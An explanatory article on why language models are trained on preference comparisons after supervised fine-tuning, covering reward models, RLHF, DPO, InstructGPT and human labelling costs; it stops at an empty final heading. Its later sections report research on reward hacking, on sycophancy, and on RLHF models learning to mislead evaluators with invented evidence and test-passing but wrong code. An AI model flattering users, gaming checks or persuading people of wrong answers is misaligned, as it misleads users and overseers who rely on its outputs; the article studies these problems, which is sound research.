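# Why language models are trained on comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, and what negative signals add

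## What does each training stage ask of the model?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To turn one into an assistant, developers usually train it first on a very large body of general text, then on example answers to the kinds of request that users make, and then on judgements that one answer is better than another. The last two stages differ in what people have to produce for them and in the quantity that the training optimises, though they seem to overlap, since whoever writes a good example answer has already judged what a good answer looks like.

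### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token throughout a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. The model picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill at code and mathematics this way, but it learns to predict bad text as faithfully as good text.

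*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should know that the misconception exists but should not assert it in half of its answers. Next-token prediction on general text does not teach the model to know about a misconception without asserting it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Its data consist of demonstrations, each of them a prompt $x$ with one example answer $y$, and the training raises the probability of that answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it (RLHF Book's *Course Prereqs*, part of an online textbook, set out this factorisation). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns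 the sum into a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model in training treated as a probability distribution over answers. Its parameters are $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.04 and a loss of about 3.2. The third token alone contributes 2.3 of that loss, and training pushes hardest on the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

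In SFT, according to the course slides *Alignment of LLMs (Part 1)*, the loss covers only the answer's tokens, and the prompt serves as context. The slides also describe teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. As a result, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during SFT.

According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, SFT mainly teaches a model to reply in a question-and-answer format, and often to repeat particular sequences of tokens. Slides for Stanford University's language-processing course CS224N (2026) name two weaknesses of SFT besides the cost of collecting answers. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer, but the loss treats one person's response as the target. The loss also penalises all token-level errors equally,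 although some are far worse than others. A model can incur the same penalty for giving a low probability to the correct name of a capital city as for giving a low probability to a slightly unusual adjective.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Clawdemy's *Lesson* on how preferences become reward signals gives an example of what SFT can leave undone. The example comes from the fifth autumn 2025 lecture of CME 295, Stanford's course on transformers and large language models, taught by Afshine Amidi and Shervine Amidi. A user asks a freshly fine-tuned model for a new activity to do with a teddy bear, and the model advises the user not to spend much time with the teddy bear. The reply is grammatical and on topic, but it is unhelpful and a little mean, and there is no way to record that in a set of demonstrations.

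A preference pair does have such a place, because it consists of one prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. For the teddy bear prompt, the chosen answer might call teddy bears great companions and offer three things to do with one, and the rejected answer would be the curt reply. Developers commonly collect such pairs by giving the SFT model the same prompt twice and asking a person to pick the better answer. The model chooses tokens with some randomness so that the two answers differ. The Amidis also mention a more laborious method for fixing a known fault, in which a labeller rewrites a bad answer from real use, and the original and the rewrite form the pair.

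A label of this kind says only "this one". To get a training signal out of it, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise, and the common choice is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

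The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0, the two answers are equally likely to win. The better answer wins about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, about 88% with a gap of 2, and about 95% with a gap of 3. The formula therefore allows for disagreement and careless labels.

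The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount, such as 100, to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, a result that Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. Comparisons can therefore show that one reply about the teddy bear is better than another, but not whether either is good.

The reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers often build it from the SFT model, adding a final layer that outputs a single number where the original produced token probabilities. Its loss, averaged over all the pairs, is

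$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $\phi$ for the reward model's own parameters. If the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it gives them equal scores, 0.69; if it has them the wrong way round by one point, 1.31. Although the network learns from pairs, it afterwards scores one answer at a time, including answers that no person has ever read. That makes it useful, and it also makes the labelling instructions important. A network fitted to judgements about helpfulness will score helpfulness, and the Amidis warn that human ratings are very sensitive to the guidelines that raters receive.

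### From scores to a new policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself, this loop tends to go wrong, so the standard objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

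The first term is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. The second measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this distance.

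Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from drifting towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It also keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas a policy trained only to maximise reward would settle on one high-scoring reply. The Amidis explain the first danger, known as reward hacking, with a comparison that Clawdemy's *Lesson* on RLHF and DPO retells. A lecturer who wants to be informative but can measure only applause will find that jokes get the most, and will drift towards stand-up comedy.

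It helps to see how strongly $\beta$ acts. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely and whose scores differ by one point. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. The reference probability stays in the formula as a multiplier throughout, so an answer that the SFT model almost never produces needs a very large score before it becomes common.

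Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. The usual alternative was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves the policy in small, capped steps. PPO uses a lot of memory because, by the Amidis' count, it holds four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a network that estimates how well an average answer would score. It also gets less feedback from each answer than SFT does, because the reward model gives one number for the whole answer, whereas SFT supplies a target for every token.

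Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation turns the exact solution around. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula for both answers. Since only the gap between the scores counts, and since $Z(x)$ is the same for two answers to one prompt, the term that nobody could compute drops out. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the policy itself, again averaged over the pairs:

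$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with a different score. An answer now scores well if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every answer has a score of zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. For the loss on a pair to fall to 0.31 at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise by the same factor of 22,000. This takes only a small change per token, because the changes multiply over the length of the answer. In an answer of 100 tokens, an average rise of about 10% in each token's probability is enough, even if the rejected answer's probability stays the same. But the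 loss also has a term for the rejected answer, and the gradient pushes that answer's probability down while pushing the chosen answer's up.

DPO runs much like SFT and needs two networks in memory, while PPO needs four. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Two years later, the Amidis still recommended DPO for its simplicity but noted that PPO had performed slightly better in some comparisons.

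PPO and DPO differ in where their answers come from. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as people writing demonstrations, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. RLHF with PPO is on-policy, since the policy writes new answers in every round for the reward model to score. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs. Liu draws the same contrast in *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*. Pairs sampled from the SFT model start out on-policy and become less so as training changes the model, while pairs written by a different model are off-policy from the start. In that second case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model, which brings the starting point closer to the data.

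### InstructGPT, the historical pattern

The sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and divided the work as follows.

| Stage | What the contractors supplied | Training prompts |
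|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer to each prompt | about 13,000 |
| Reward model | A ranking of several model answers to each prompt | about 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers | about 31,000 |

Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the models, and contractors wrote the others. In the reward-model set, 45.6% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing and another 11.2% for brainstorming, so most of them were like the dog and grasshopper task, with many good answers and no single correct one. According to slides from UC Berkeley (2026), contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest policy. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts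 yielded at least about 200,000 comparisons. Most of the answers came from the SFT models, and a smaller share came from policies already trained with PPO. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and fitting a new reward model to them.

The contractors then judged the results on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These well-known results measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, since GPT-3 had been through neither.

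The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better measure of the later stage. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against that model, a gap of about one point by the Bradley–Terry formula. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and the resulting models beat the SFT model only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. Replacing the contractors' demonstrations with public ones therefore lowered the rating by about as much as RLHF had raised it.

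The 73.4% is still not a clean measure of what comparisons add. InstructGPT had the same training as the SFT model, plus the judgements on 33,000 prompts and a long further round of training. The result doesn't show what the same contractors could have achieved by spending those hours on more demonstrations. Many of the judges had also supplied the training preferences, though in a preliminary check, contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. After RLHF, the models also did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing some ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage.

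Today's pipelines are longer. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026) places a mid-training stage, which uses smaller amounts of more specialised text, between pretraining and SFT. The autumn 2026 syllabus of Stanford University's CME 295 covers preference tuning alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, supplies the score. Some developers have also reordered or merged the stages. But the arrangement most courses still teach first is SFT followed by some form of preference optimisation, and the reasons teachers give for it have changed little.

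### Reasons for a separate stage

During the Amidis' lecture, a student asked why people don't just write more demonstrations if the model answers badly because of the ones it was trained on. For example, someone could add a kind reply about the teddy bear to the SFT data and train the model again.

The stages differ partly in the labour they require from people. Writing a great poem is much harder than reading two poems and saying which is better, so the Amidis expect good demonstrations to be slow and expensive to collect in the numbers required. Rafailov and colleagues similarly say in passing that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

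The Amidis also say that the prompts in a demonstration set have to cover the model's tasks in sensible proportions, because too many translation examples bias the model towards translating. An example added to fix one bad habit may shift the model's behaviour elsewhere. They say preference tuning largely avoids this because it works on answers that the model already gives.

The remaining reason is that demonstrations only show the model what to imitate. A preference pair also includes a worse answer, which lets developers "inject some negative signal", in the lecture's phrase. SFT does lower the probability of some other answers when it raises the probability of a demonstration, because probabilities add up to one. But the loss doesn't specify which answers should become less likely, so it doesn't target the unkind reply about the teddy bear any more than other text the model might have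 written.

Slides from UMass Amherst list similar limits: SFT is expensive, tends to affect other tasks and lacks negative examples. They add that fine-tuning on unfamiliar material could make a model hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods as facts. Agreement among lecturers is weak evidence because they draw on the same few papers. The claims about labour and balance are empirical and could hold for some tasks but not others. The claim that SFT lacks negative signals follows from the form of its data, but experiments are needed to measure how much such signals improve a model.

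The Amidis caution that "preference tuning is not the answer to everything." When a model plainly misbehaves, it is sometimes better to fix the demonstrations. If the teddy bear reply came from a contractor who brushed off similar questions in the SFT data, correcting those few examples would be more direct than collecting thousands of comparisons.

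## Is it easier for people to compare two answers than to write a good one?

When the Amidis say that judging two poems is easier than writing a great one, they combine claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an hour of comparing should produce more useful training data than an hour of writing. The second is that people may recognise answers that are better than any they could write, in which case comparisons could take a model past its human teachers. The third is that people judge more reliably when they choose between two answers than when they score each one alone. This claim explains why developers ask for comparisons and not marks out of ten. Researchers have tested the third claim fairly well, but they have hardly tested the first.

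### Time

The best-known early figures come from simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, slightly more than the $25 spent on computing.

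Comparing can therefore be very quick. But nobody wrote or performed a demonstration to measure this against, because a person has no obvious way to demonstrate a backflip in Hopper's body.

Comparing texts takes longer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the training set took thousands of hours of their time. If "thousands" means 2,000, each comparison took almost two minutes, partly because the labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. But the summaries were at most 48 tokens long, or roughly 35 words, and someone who has just read the post could perhaps write that much in two minutes. Comparing should save more time with a long essay or a computer program, which takes hours to write, while a reader may see quickly that one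 version is better.

A direct test would give the same people equal time to write answers and to compare them, then train one model on the demonstrations and another on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues considered such a baseline but left it out as "prohibitively expensive". They expected comparisons to help most on tasks where demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) credits reinforcement learning with "cost and time effectiveness" but gives no timings to support this.

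### Choosing and scoring

The evidence on consistency is better. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to score the items one by one or to pick the higher item in each pair. To compare the two groups, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher score.

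| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
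| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means the share of judgements on which workers disagreed. Comparing did better in every row, but its advantage was smallest for the taglines, and rating taglines is the task most like judging a language model's answers. The times cover the whole task, and pairing items can reduce the number of responses, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean that each response was faster. If the ten photographs made five pairs, each comparison took about 6 seconds and each age estimate took 7.

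Comparisons can work better than scores, even though a list of scores should contain every comparison and more information besides. Shah and colleagues suggest that choosing between two items is a different mental task from scoring each and subtracting. Choosing also avoids some familiar problems with scores, such as one marker being harsher than another or the same marker growing harsher during the afternoon.

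Scores have an advantage of their own, which is that each one can carry more information. A mark from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, while a comparison gives one of two. Shah and colleagues worked out how this trades off against noise. Suppose that people make $n$ judgements, spread evenly over $d$ items, and that the random error in a score has standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The average squared error of the best estimate of an item's quality is then

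$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

The error for comparisons lies between two constant multiples of $d\,\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\sigma_o$ is the noise in comparing and the constants depend on how far apart the items are. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so which method is better depends strongly on the noise and not on the amount of data. Halving the noise reduces the error as much as making four times as many judgements. They advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing a method.

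Their own data support this. When they estimated the true values from five workers at a time, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had been only a little less noisy, scores had slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons still ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks the researchers analysed this way.

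Christiano and colleagues also say that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they give no figures for this. Their experiment used a program that knew the true reward instead of a human judge. On the robot tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither method was reliably better on the Atari games. Because the program never made a mistake, the experiment tests which kind of signal a reward model learns from more easily, but it doesn't test how consistent people are.

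Most of the 2026 work on AI judges favours comparing answers over scoring them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. Their judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 by averaging repeated judgements would take about seven scores per reply but fewer than two comparisons. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankers more often, 73% of the time against 63% to 69% for the separate scores.

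A larger test, *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), used human emotion ratings as its standard. A scale built from five AI judges' comparisons agreed with those ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores from single judges did. Some of that gain may come from pooling five judges.

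Comparing candidates isn't always better than scoring them individually. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) tested a model with 2 billion parameters on five benchmarks and found that individual scoring remained competitive overall. Showing the model all the candidates together helped on some tasks, such as choosing a software tool, but did not guarantee that it compared them effectively.

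Developers can also collect both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues for using cheap ratings to sort good items roughly from bad ones, then using comparisons on the best items, which ratings separate poorly. Its experiments assume that a comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating. The timings from Mechanical Turk point the other way, but the assumption is not absurd for long answers, because a judge has to read two of them to make a comparison.

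### Going beyond the people who write the demonstrations

If people could recognise a good answer only when they could also write one, a model trained on their comparisons would have no obvious way to surpass their demonstrations. The summarisation experiment is a good place to check whether a model can surpass them, because its summaries can be compared with human-written ones.

Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned models built like GPT-3 on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries of them. They then trained the models with RLHF, using labellers' comparisons of pairs of summaries from the models and the posters. To evaluate the models, they had labellers choose between a model's summary and the poster's.

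The supervised models did slightly worse than the people they imitated. One with about 13 billion parameters won 43% of these contests, while a model a tenth of that size won 61% after training on comparisons. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons won about 65%, even after a correction for the feedback-trained models' longer summaries. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the 6.7-billion model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those of a supervised model of the same size.

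So comparisons did take the models past their demonstrations. How impressive this is depends on the quality of the demonstrations, which were summaries that Reddit users had quickly added to the end of their posts. The researchers found a similar problem in a collection of news articles, where labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary supplied with it. They inspected 20 cases in which the preference was strong, and found that 13 of the supplied summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The result shows that a model can surpass the average quality of its examples, but we don't know whether it could surpass the best summaries the labellers could write, because the researchers didn't ask them to write any.

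Meta reported an experience closer to that stronger claim. It began building the Llama 2 chat models with public instruction data, but found much of it poor and set aside millions of outside examples in favour of a smaller set that it commissioned. It stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. By then it had checked 180 examples by hand and found, to its surprise, that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written. More demonstrations of the same quality seemed unlikely to improve the model much, so Meta moved its annotators towards comparisons and collected about 1.4 million of them.

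*Llama 2* also argues for the change more generally. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained to imitate them learns their weak answers along with their strong ones and can become no better than the best annotators. Annotators "arguably" differ less when they compare answers, and their comparisons teach the reward model to give the weak answers low scores. The model also sometimes writes good answers that no annotator would have thought of, and annotators can still recognize them, much as people who cannot paint can judge paintings. Many on the team at first preferred demonstrations for their richer training signal, but changed their minds after seeing the results.

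Each step of the argument is plausible, but the evidence given for it is weak. Meta checked 180 examples and published no scores. The check is a reason to try comparisons, and it shows that the model had caught up with the annotators Meta had hired. Better writers might have raised the cap, since Meta also found that different annotation suppliers led to markedly different models.

### What the label leaves out

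A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit of information, and less in practice because labellers make mistakes. In the summarisation project, two labellers agreed on a pair 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If each pair has one better answer and labellers miss it independently and equally often, each labeller is right about 83% of the time and one label carries about a third of a bit. A demonstration gives the model more to learn from because it is a whole answer, and the model can learn from every token.

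Comparisons are least informative when the two answers are close in quality. Llama 2's annotators marked how much better the chosen answer was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored the chosen answer higher in 80.7% of pairs at the top level but only 54.7% at the bottom, barely above chance. Meta also used these ratings in the reward model's loss, where it subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores. The margin was larger for pairs with a clear winner, so the model had to separate those pairs more widely. This kept some of the information about strength of preference that is lost when annotators only pick the better answer.

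The answer people prefer can still be a bad one. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, which Meta knew only because its annotators also labelled the answers for safety.

A comparison also doesn't record why the person chose one answer. The friendlier reply about the teddy bear might have won for its warmth, its three suggestions or its length, and a reward model needs many other pairs to learn which. People can write the reason down instead. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model revised its own summaries using written human feedback and then trained on the best revisions. With only 100 pieces of feedback, its summaries beat human-written ones 51% of the time (±5 points), compared with 44% (±5) when it trained on its unrevised summaries. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a short written explanation can be as useful for training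 as many comparisons.

### Judges with the wrong tastes

Labellers don't record why they prefer an answer, so a reward model can learn reasons they would be reluctant to admit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such reasons in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe the two answers in each pair by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

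Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can amplify a small preference. Going from 50% to 56% corresponds to a gap of 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for a reward model that had learned this gap would produce an answer that agrees with the user about 11 times as often as an equally good one that doesn't.

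As Sharma and colleagues optimised answers harder against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) increased and others decreased. All five assistants they tested in 2023 were sycophantic to some degree. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

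More recent work suggests that comparisons aren't the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 publicly available checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. Since the stages covered include SFT, models may already learn some of this behavior by imitating demonstrations. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add that researchers in this area don't measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, although flattery is hard to define without considering how people perceive it.

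A preference for length is another such taste. In the summarisation project, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether their reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, the largest reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model had a stronger preference for length than the people it learned from. When the researchers trained policies increasingly hard against an earlier reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the model's predicted preferences were the opposite of people's real ones.

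### Convincing answers that are wrong

Anyone who looks for a bias towards length can see it. Errors that people cannot detect are a harder test of the claim that people recognise good answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct results.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to check it and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came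 from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how their evaluators checked code.

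| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

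Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The models had mostly become more persuasive. After RLHF they supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to try. With the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The conditions made the evaluators' task difficult. They had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. They also judged one output at a time, and a second answer arguing the opposite case might have exposed some of the errors. But lifting the time limit when collecting the training data wasn't enough. The people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet using that model led to the largest rise in evaluators' errors.

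Having more time to judge does help. The answer key for the reading task comes from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so people can eventually recognise the right answers. But Wen and colleagues consider such judgements too expensive for large-scale training. The claims about time and ability conflict here, because quick judgements make comparison cheap, but people are also most easily misled by a persuasive wrong answer when they judge quickly.

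Clearer instructions can help when labellers and researchers disagree about what makes a summary good. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore wrote a ranked list of criteria, with faithfulness to the post at the top and style at the bottom, trained each labeller on it and kept a chat room open for hard cases. On one subset of pairs, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Taking the majority of three labellers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%, but tripled the cost. Clearer criteria still won't help labellers find errors they don't have time to look for.

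The remaining option is help from other models, which both Stiennon and colleagues and Wen and colleagues call for. Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting deliberately planted faults, but did no better than chance on the misleading answers that RLHF had produced. Sharma and colleagues had more success with a simple change to the reward model for Claude 2, which sometimes scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. They added to its input a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Picking the best of many answers by the new scores gave more truthful results than picking by the old ones. Evidently, the reward model could already identify some of the better answers, though its usual scores had not ranked them first.

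## Is judging also easier for a model to learn than answering?

Training a policy with a reward model often works better than training it directly on the comparisons, as basic DPO does. This is surprising because the reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from those comparisons. Training the policy on the reward model's scores can't add to that information and may lose some, because the reward model fits the comparisons imperfectly. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, since no person judges them.

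In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined six possible reasons why two-stage training can work better than direct training on a fixed set of pairs. In two-stage training, a reward model scores new answers for the policy to learn from. The reason the researchers found most convincing is that models learn to judge answers more easily than to write them.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

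Swamy and colleagues first prove that the two routes should end at the same policy under ideal conditions. The proof uses the idea behind DPO, that a policy can also serve as a reward model. In this proof, an answer's score is the logarithm of its probability.

Suppose that developers can choose only reward models of this form, so that every available reward model corresponds to an available policy. Direct training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities best explain the labels under the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting a reward model means choosing from the same set by the same standard, so it must arrive at $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The second stage then looks for the policy with the highest average score plus a bonus for varied answers, which replaces the KL penalty in the simplest version of the theorem. The solution is

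$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{1} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

because the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. Two-stage training has gone a longer way round to the same place.

For example, suppose labellers prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time. The reward model that fits this best scores A higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and the best policy for those scores gives A three times as often as B. Direct training also sets the odds at three to one, because the formula predicts 75% at those odds.

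The theorem assumes that both procedures find the exact optimum and that the reward models and policies match one to one. A second version includes the reference model and assumes that the network can represent the best policies. In practice, developers come fairly close to meeting the matching condition, since the reward model and the policy often differ only in the last layer. That makes the advantage of two-stage training harder to explain.

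SPIN treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, with a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to that of SFT. The model's probabilities always add up to one, so pushing down its own answers in proportion to how often it gives them has no effect on average. A negative signal of this sort has to distinguish worse answers from better ones to teach the model more than SFT does.

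### The summarisation experiments

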